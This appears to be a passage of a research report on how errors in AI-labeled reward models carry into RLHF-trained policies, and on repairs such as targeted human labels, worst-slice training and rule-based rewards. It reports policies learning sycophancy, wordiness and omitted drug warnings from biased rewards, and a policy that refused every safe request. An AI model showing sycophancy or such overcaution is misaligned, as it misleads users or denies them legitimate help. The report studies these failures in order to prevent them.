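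When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. This is another reason to build the AI-trained and human-trained reward models on the same base model. Results also dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different mixes of prompts.

Some evidence suggests that weak categories matter more than the average. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, nine reward models each chose training answers for a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes better than accuracy in its stronger ones, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. With only nine reward models, though, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about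 0.3 to 0.96. The researchers also removed unsafe prompts, so safety wasn't among the categories.

### Errors that do no damage

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) make the best case that not every gap carries over. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, they show mathematically, for a simplified policy, that some wrong scores barely affect training and that others help it.

A wrong ranking is usually harmless if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. Suppose the policy's answers to the warfarin question average 1.0, while the fluent answer scores 0.3 and the warning answer 0.1. The ranking is wrong, but training makes both answers less likely. Errors on answers the policy hardly ever writes also do little harm. The proof of this covers only a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer those answers have to be, exponentially so.

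A reward model's error can help if it underrates a mediocre answer that the policy already gives often. If a policy usually tells people to ask their doctor and that reply scores fairly well, the policy might keep giving it and never learn to name the bleeding risk. A low score would train the policy toward a better answer.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to revise pairwise accuracy. Their version counts a pair as an error only if the worse answer scores at least as high as both the better answer and the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 across 13 reward models and four small policies, and was sometimes negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of the true reward, so they can't show what happens to a harm that reward models generally miss.

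Such effects may partly explain why the less accurate AI-trained reward model in the 2023 Google comparison led to the more harmless policy. But a developer can't assume that a particular gap won't hurt the trained policy, because that depends on what the starting policy writes, which a fixed test set doesn't measure.

### Errors that spread

Training can also spread a habit beyond the prompts where the reward model encouraged it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The company applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but during training mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

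The habit remained far rarer outside the Nerdy personality, where the published shares imply that a response was almost 80 times less likely to mention a goblin. Some of the spread probably came from reusing the model's own answers as training data for later models. GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Mentioning goblins is harmless, and nobody has shown that omitting a drug warning would spread in the same way. But a developer who checks the trained model only on the prompts where the reward model is weak could miss some of the effect.

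### What can mask or repair a gap

Few developers train a policy with one reward model and nothing else. The penalty for drift limits the damage. In the earlier example, harmful answers would rise from 20% to 65% with a $\beta\Delta$ of 2, but only to 29% with a $\beta\Delta$ of 0.5. The penalty limits improvement just as much, because the formula applies equally to good and bad changes.

Other reward signals can restrain a fault until the mix of signals changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Most of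 the company's tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. The added reward came from people's ratings, so adding human feedback can expose a gap too.

Separate safety training can repair some gaps directly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes training policies on an AI judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is safe. After this training, attacks on a Llama model using HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 4% and 15% of the time in two runs. The policies became less helpful, but adding a reward for helpfulness restored most of what was lost. The judge's fees came to about $2 per run. These results are encouraging for openly harmful requests, but the method would do little about a missing drug warning unless the judge detected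 the omission, and an AI judge might well miss the same omissions as the AI labeler.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that correcting one bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, can shift optimization pressure onto a related one, such as a preference for confident answers. A fixed test set doesn't reveal this shift, so the paper recommends checking answers from the optimized policy.

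Even an unbiased reward model can strengthen a bad habit that tends to accompany good writing. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models showed no preference for a particular keyword when answers were otherwise similar. In best-of-n selection, they still gave a manipulated policy's answers higher average scores when those answers contained the keyword, because they were better in other ways. The same could happen with the warfarin question. A reward model might always prefer an answer with the warning to the same answer after a pharmacist deletes the warning, but still choose a fluent answer without the warning over a clumsy one that includes it.

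### How much direct evidence is there?

Only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 link a reward model's accuracy on one kind of material to the policy's behavior on the same kind. The closest, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), edited the final layer of existing reward models to make them rely less on features such as length, confidence and flattery. Editing raised the accuracy of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, from 20% to 56% on Chatbot Arena pairs where style conflicted with the users' preference.

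They then trained two small policies with the original and edited versions, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the answers. Lower scores are better for wordiness and sycophancy:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary wordiness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
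| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The reward model that was far below chance on style made both policies wordier and more sycophantic than they were at the start. The edited version reversed most or all of both increases, at similar or better quality. For Llama, the policies trained with the two versions had almost identical quality (4.02 and 4.01), so a developer comparing only quality would have missed the difference. The test used one reward model, and the differences in sycophancy are small.

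Shapira and colleagues found that best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers had higher average scores than corrections, and reduced it on prompts where corrections scored higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in theory how a labeling bias passes through the reward model to the policy, but leaves open how large the effect is in real systems.

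The evidence that a reward model's gap carries over to the model trained with it is reasonably good for mathematics, style and sycophancy, but thin for safety. No published study appears to have trained one policy with an AI-trained reward model and another with a human-trained one, where the two had a known gap on subtly harmful answers, and then had experts compare the policies' responses to new prompts that can draw such answers.

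## Can a small set of human labels close the gap?

A thousand human labels can fix a reward model's weakness on a slice of prompts or barely change it, depending on where the developer adds them and what the developer does with the AI labels already in that slice. Mixed-label reward models usually train on far more AI labels than human ones, so human labels spread across the whole training set are heavily outnumbered in every slice.

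### Where to put 1,000 human labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI labels, and 3,000 of them are for pairs with subtly harmful answers. The AI labeler gets 40% of those wrong, so 1,800 are right and 1,200 are wrong. The developer can afford 1,000 human labels on new pairs. Assume for now that the human labels are all correct.

If the developer picks the 1,000 new pairs at random, about 30 fall in the slice, and the share of correct labels there rises from 60% to 60.4%. Picking all 1,000 from the slice raises that share to 70%. If the developer also drops the slice's AI labels, only the 1,000 new labels remain there, all correct.

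If the AI's errors are scattered at random, 60% may already be enough, since training averages them out. The dangerous case is when all 1,200 errors concern one kind of pair, such as answers with a missing warning, and the labeler gets every such pair wrong. The last column below covers that case, assuming that 40% of any pairs drawn from the slice are of this kind:

| What the developer does | Correct labels in the slice | Correct labels on missing-warning pairs |
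|---|---|---|
| Uses AI labels only | 60% | 0% |
| Adds 1,000 human labels at random | 60.4% | 1% |
| Adds all 1,000 in the slice | 70% | 25% |
| Replaces 1,000 of the slice's AI labels | 73% | 33% |
| Adds all 1,000 in the slice and counts each four times | 83% | 57% |
| Adds all 1,000 in the slice and drops its AI labels | 100% | 100% |

When the AI labels have systematic errors, 1,200 AI labels outweigh 400 human labels, even if the human labels target the right pairs. The human labels can outweigh the AI labels only if each one counts more than three times as much, or if the developer removes the AI labels. Replacing AI labels works better than adding human ones because each correction also removes an error. A developer who knew to relabel only missing-warning pairs could make 83% of the labels on those pairs correct.

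Moving the human labels away from other prompts barely lowers label accuracy there. If the AI labeler is right on 90% of the other 97,000 pairs, 970 extra human labels would raise that to only 90.1%. Finding the pairs takes more work, since collecting 1,000 new ones from a 3% slice means screening about 33,000. Dropping the AI labels also discards 1,800 correct ones, so the reward model learns from fewer kinds of hazard. Giving the human labels more weight also amplifies any mistakes in them.

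The gain depends on the human labels being correct. If 10% of them are wrong, adding all 1,000 labels in the slice gives 67.5% instead of 70%. If they come from crowd workers who get 60% of such pairs wrong, it gives 55%, which is worse than using the AI labels alone.

### Sending people to the doubtful labels

A developer who doesn't know which AI labels are wrong can look for likely errors. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on the labels, and then checked how much higher the model scored the response GPT-4o had chosen than the other one. People relabeled pairs where the chosen response scored only slightly higher or scored lower. In the next round, the researchers repeated each human label four times, left out many of the doubtful AI labels, and trained again.

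When people labeled 6% of HH-RLHF, test accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each of these labels improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a randomly placed human label on HH-RLHF, and about 5 times as much on the summaries.

Most of the gain depended on repeating the human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, so that the AI labels didn't outweigh the human ones. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds with no human labels gave 75.7% on HH-RLHF. Adding targeted human labels without those two steps gave 75.8%, and adding them with both steps gave 87.7%. Repeating the human labels eight times worked less well than repeating them a moderate number of times, probably because the model overfitted to them. Simply mixing human and AI labels had also given disappointing results in Lee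 and colleagues' experiment.

These gains are probably larger than the original human labels would have given. Before using the labels, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on them and flipped the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. This removed real errors, but it also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict. Xu and colleagues reported no results by slice.

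The method can also miss systematic errors. If the AI labeler always prefers the fluent answer to the one with a warning, the reward model learns the same preference, so the labels on those pairs look safe. The researchers had people check a sample of the labels that looked safe, but it was less than 0.1% of the data. In the example above, that would be at most 100 pairs, of which about one would have a missing warning.

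Other ways of choosing pairs have similar problems. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has people label pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards, so it misses pairs that the reward model ranks confidently but wrongly. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested AI judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better, and the judges' confidence was worse than chance at predicting which verdicts were right. Ordinary noise in human labels can also erase the advantage of careful selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the selection methods it tested beat random choice on simulated control tasks with real crowd labels.

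The Skywork pipeline looks for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, so it can find confident errors if its human-verified set contains at least one example of the same kind. In a one-round test, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled pairs increased their gain by 0.9 points.

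The improvement depended heavily on the information and tools the annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Those who also had guidance for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants improved it by 3.2 points.

These experiments give only averages, but the finished model's category scores on RewardBench 2 can be compared with those of its predecessor of the same size. Factuality rose from 69.9 to 84.6, precise instruction following from 42.5 to 66.2, and safety from 93.3 to 96.7. The human labels can't explain all of this gain, because the training data also grew from about 80,000 pairs to 26 million. Some of the gain may not be real, since Land and Bikel found that this model matches an unusual number of suspect benchmark labels.

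### Correcting the AI labeler itself

A small human sample can also go into improving the labeler, which then relabels everything. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried two ways of doing this with the same 3,349 human labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, Mistral-Small. One was to fine-tune the whole judge. The other left the judge alone and trained a probe on its internal activity to predict which answer people prefer. They tested both on 590 other pairs, with these results:

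| Test pairs | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.7% | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| JudgeBench | 54.8% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| PKU safety pairs | 71.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| All pairs except safety | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% |
| All pairs | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |

Fine-tuning on human labels lowered accuracy on safety by almost 15 points but raised it on the rest of the test. Judging from the published averages, about 226 of the test pairs were about safety, so a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. If safety had made up 3% of the test instead of 38%, overall accuracy would have risen by about 2 points. The researchers didn't tune the training settings, so more careful fine-tuning might have avoided the drop.

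The probe kept the judge's safety accuracy but didn't improve it. Its gains were largest where surface features such as length mislead the judge. On RewardBench 2, a classifier that uses only length is more accurate than the probe, so some of the probe's improvement there may come from learning about length. Training a probe this way seems promising for correcting a bias toward polished answers, but these results provide no evidence that it fixes errors on safety prompts.

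### Training for the worst slice

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and a 3% slice contributes little to an average. Worst-slice training gives extra weight to whichever slice currently has the highest loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) includes a version that balances the two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\chi)\sum_{g} \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g + \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g$$

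Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the loss on slice $g$, $\mu_g$ is the slice's normal weight, and $\chi$ sets how much the worst slice counts. The paper uses this formula to train a policy directly, but it also works for a reward model. With $\chi = 0.2$, a 3% slice with the highest loss gets 22% of the total weight. The combined weight of the other slices falls from 97% to 78%, so average performance can suffer. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes the usual drop in average accuracy as small.

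Worst-slice training can help only if the slice has correct labels, because it calculates the loss from those labels. Suppose the reward model has learned from the AI labeler to score the fluent answer 2 points above the warning answer. The loss on that pair is 0.13 with the AI's label and 2.13 with a pharmacist's. Training on the AI's labels would give the slice no extra weight, because its loss would be low. If the AI's errors are random instead, the loss stays high however well the model learns, and training puts more weight on noisy labels.

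It also needs a group label on every training example, according to *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026). Training on the preferences of annotator subgroups likewise requires knowing who belongs to which group. *PAFO* (2026), for example, takes a reward model that has learned mostly the majority's preferences and continues training it on a minority group's.

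A reward model that improves on a tagged slice of prompts may lose that gain if the mix of prompts in the slice changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method did slightly better than its rivals on the worst-performing group in a set of bird pictures, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the minority group shifted. Similarly, a reward model repaired with examples about blood thinners could fail on prompts about insulin.

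A related approach needs no tags and guards against a range of possible shifts in the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) found that it improved results on one reasoning subset of RewardBench by 23.4% and on others by 2% to 6%. Requiring too much robustness made the reward model worse.

### A separate reward model for safety

Developers can also train a second reward model on the human safety labels, so that other labels don't outweigh them. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On Meta's safety pairs, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The difference was larger, 94.3% to 89.9%, on pairs where annotators considered one answer significantly better. During policy training, Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score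 if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below a threshold. That threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set.

A later Meta system used safety labels from expert annotators to offset a bias in much cheaper user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. It sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Filtering its training data helped only slightly, so the team left the bias in place and relied on the safety reward model to counteract it. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the heart prediction between 0 and 0.3.

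The safety model limited the damage but didn't eliminate it. At the highest weight on hearts, users gave 28% more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% and safety also declined. Safety declined by a similar amount at a weight of 0.1, where helpfulness fell by only 4%.

In Han and colleagues' system, each reward model scored its own set of prompts. The safety model was trained on adversarial prompts and answers with harmful intent, and it scored only adversarial prompts. A question about knee pain would probably go to the other two reward models, which might well score the fluent answer higher. A separate safety model helps with hidden harm only if its labels include such harm and it also scores ordinary questions.

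### Written rules that an AI applies

In Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI researchers used people's effort to write and check rules instead of labeling thousands of pairs. They broke the company's safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the rule-based score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. During policy training, that score is added to an ordinary reward model's:

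$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability for statement $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to refine the instructions for the grading model. They fitted the weights on AI-written answers of known quality, so that good refusals outscored judgmental ones and both outscored harmful answers.

They compared this with adding human safety labels to the reward model's training data. Researchers who didn't know which policy had written each answer judged the results:

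| Reward used to train the policy | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the better balance, though the human labels prevented more harmful answers. Those labels made up about 1% of the reward model's data, as in the worked example. At first, the policy trained with them refused every safe request in the test, because too few of the comparisons on safe prompts showed a refusal as the worse answer. The table shows results after the team corrected this. So a small, concentrated set of human labels can change a policy drastically, and it should include comparisons on safe prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

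Refusal data can also have a large effect in the other direction. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real user conversations, reports that leaving out a step for checking refusals cut accuracy by 60% on prompts where refusing was correct.

Rules also make some human mistakes easier to fix. Mu and colleagues found that when users were at risk of self-harm, some annotators favored answers that gave a US hotline number, which is useless in other countries. Correcting this in a labeled dataset means relabeling examples, whereas a rule can simply be edited. But the grading model has to judge the statements accurately, and the largest one was correct 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

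Later work mostly tries to choose the right rules or keep track of them. Li and colleagues' data-adaptive rules raised accuracy on prompts that call for refusal but lowered it somewhat on harmless ones. Models trained with their reward model improved only slightly on a broader safety test. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on physical health rose from 47.3 to 49.6. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes QA-LIGN, which splits the reward into a check for each principle, and POLARIS, which writes policies in formal logic and traces test questions back to them. The paper's own method stores the chain of rules behind each preference label, so an auditor who finds one wrong label could look for others that depend on the same faulty rule. None of these methods supplies a rule that nobody thought to include, such as one about a drug interaction.

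### Finding the slice, then testing the repair

These repairs all work best when the developer already knows where the AI labels fail, and random human labels can help find that out. In the worked example, 1,000 random labels include about 30 from the weak slice and reveal about 12 AI errors there. If the AI labeler is wrong on 10% of everything else, they also reveal 97 other errors. A pharmacist reading all 109 could well notice that several involve missing warnings. A sensible plan is therefore to spend part of the budget on a random sample, read the errors, and spend the rest labeling prompts that fit the patterns found.

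The pairs used for the repair can't also measure its success, because the reward model may memorize them. Testing only on the model's old failures is misleading even if it never trains on them. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, two 75% accurate models that differ only in random seed disagree on about 25% of pairs. Each is right on half of those, so retraining with a new seed and no repair would correct about half of the old model's errors. It would also get wrong an equal number of pairs that the old model got right, but the test would leave those out.

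Using the human labels to steer training also makes them less reliable as a test. The Skywork pipeline uses the same human-verified pairs to guide the AI labeling and to choose which version of the reward model to keep, so a high score on those pairs would be weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Mu and colleagues had a similar problem because their automatic test reused statements from the rules they had trained with. They added the blind human evaluation partly for that reason.

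The developer should therefore set some expert labels aside for testing before starting the repair. Prediction-powered inference can produce a more precise estimate from those labels, but only if they stay out of training. Each hazard should also appear in either the repair set or the test set, but not both. If pairs about warfarin and ibuprofen appear in both, a reward model can pass the test by memorizing that combination without learning to detect other missing warnings.
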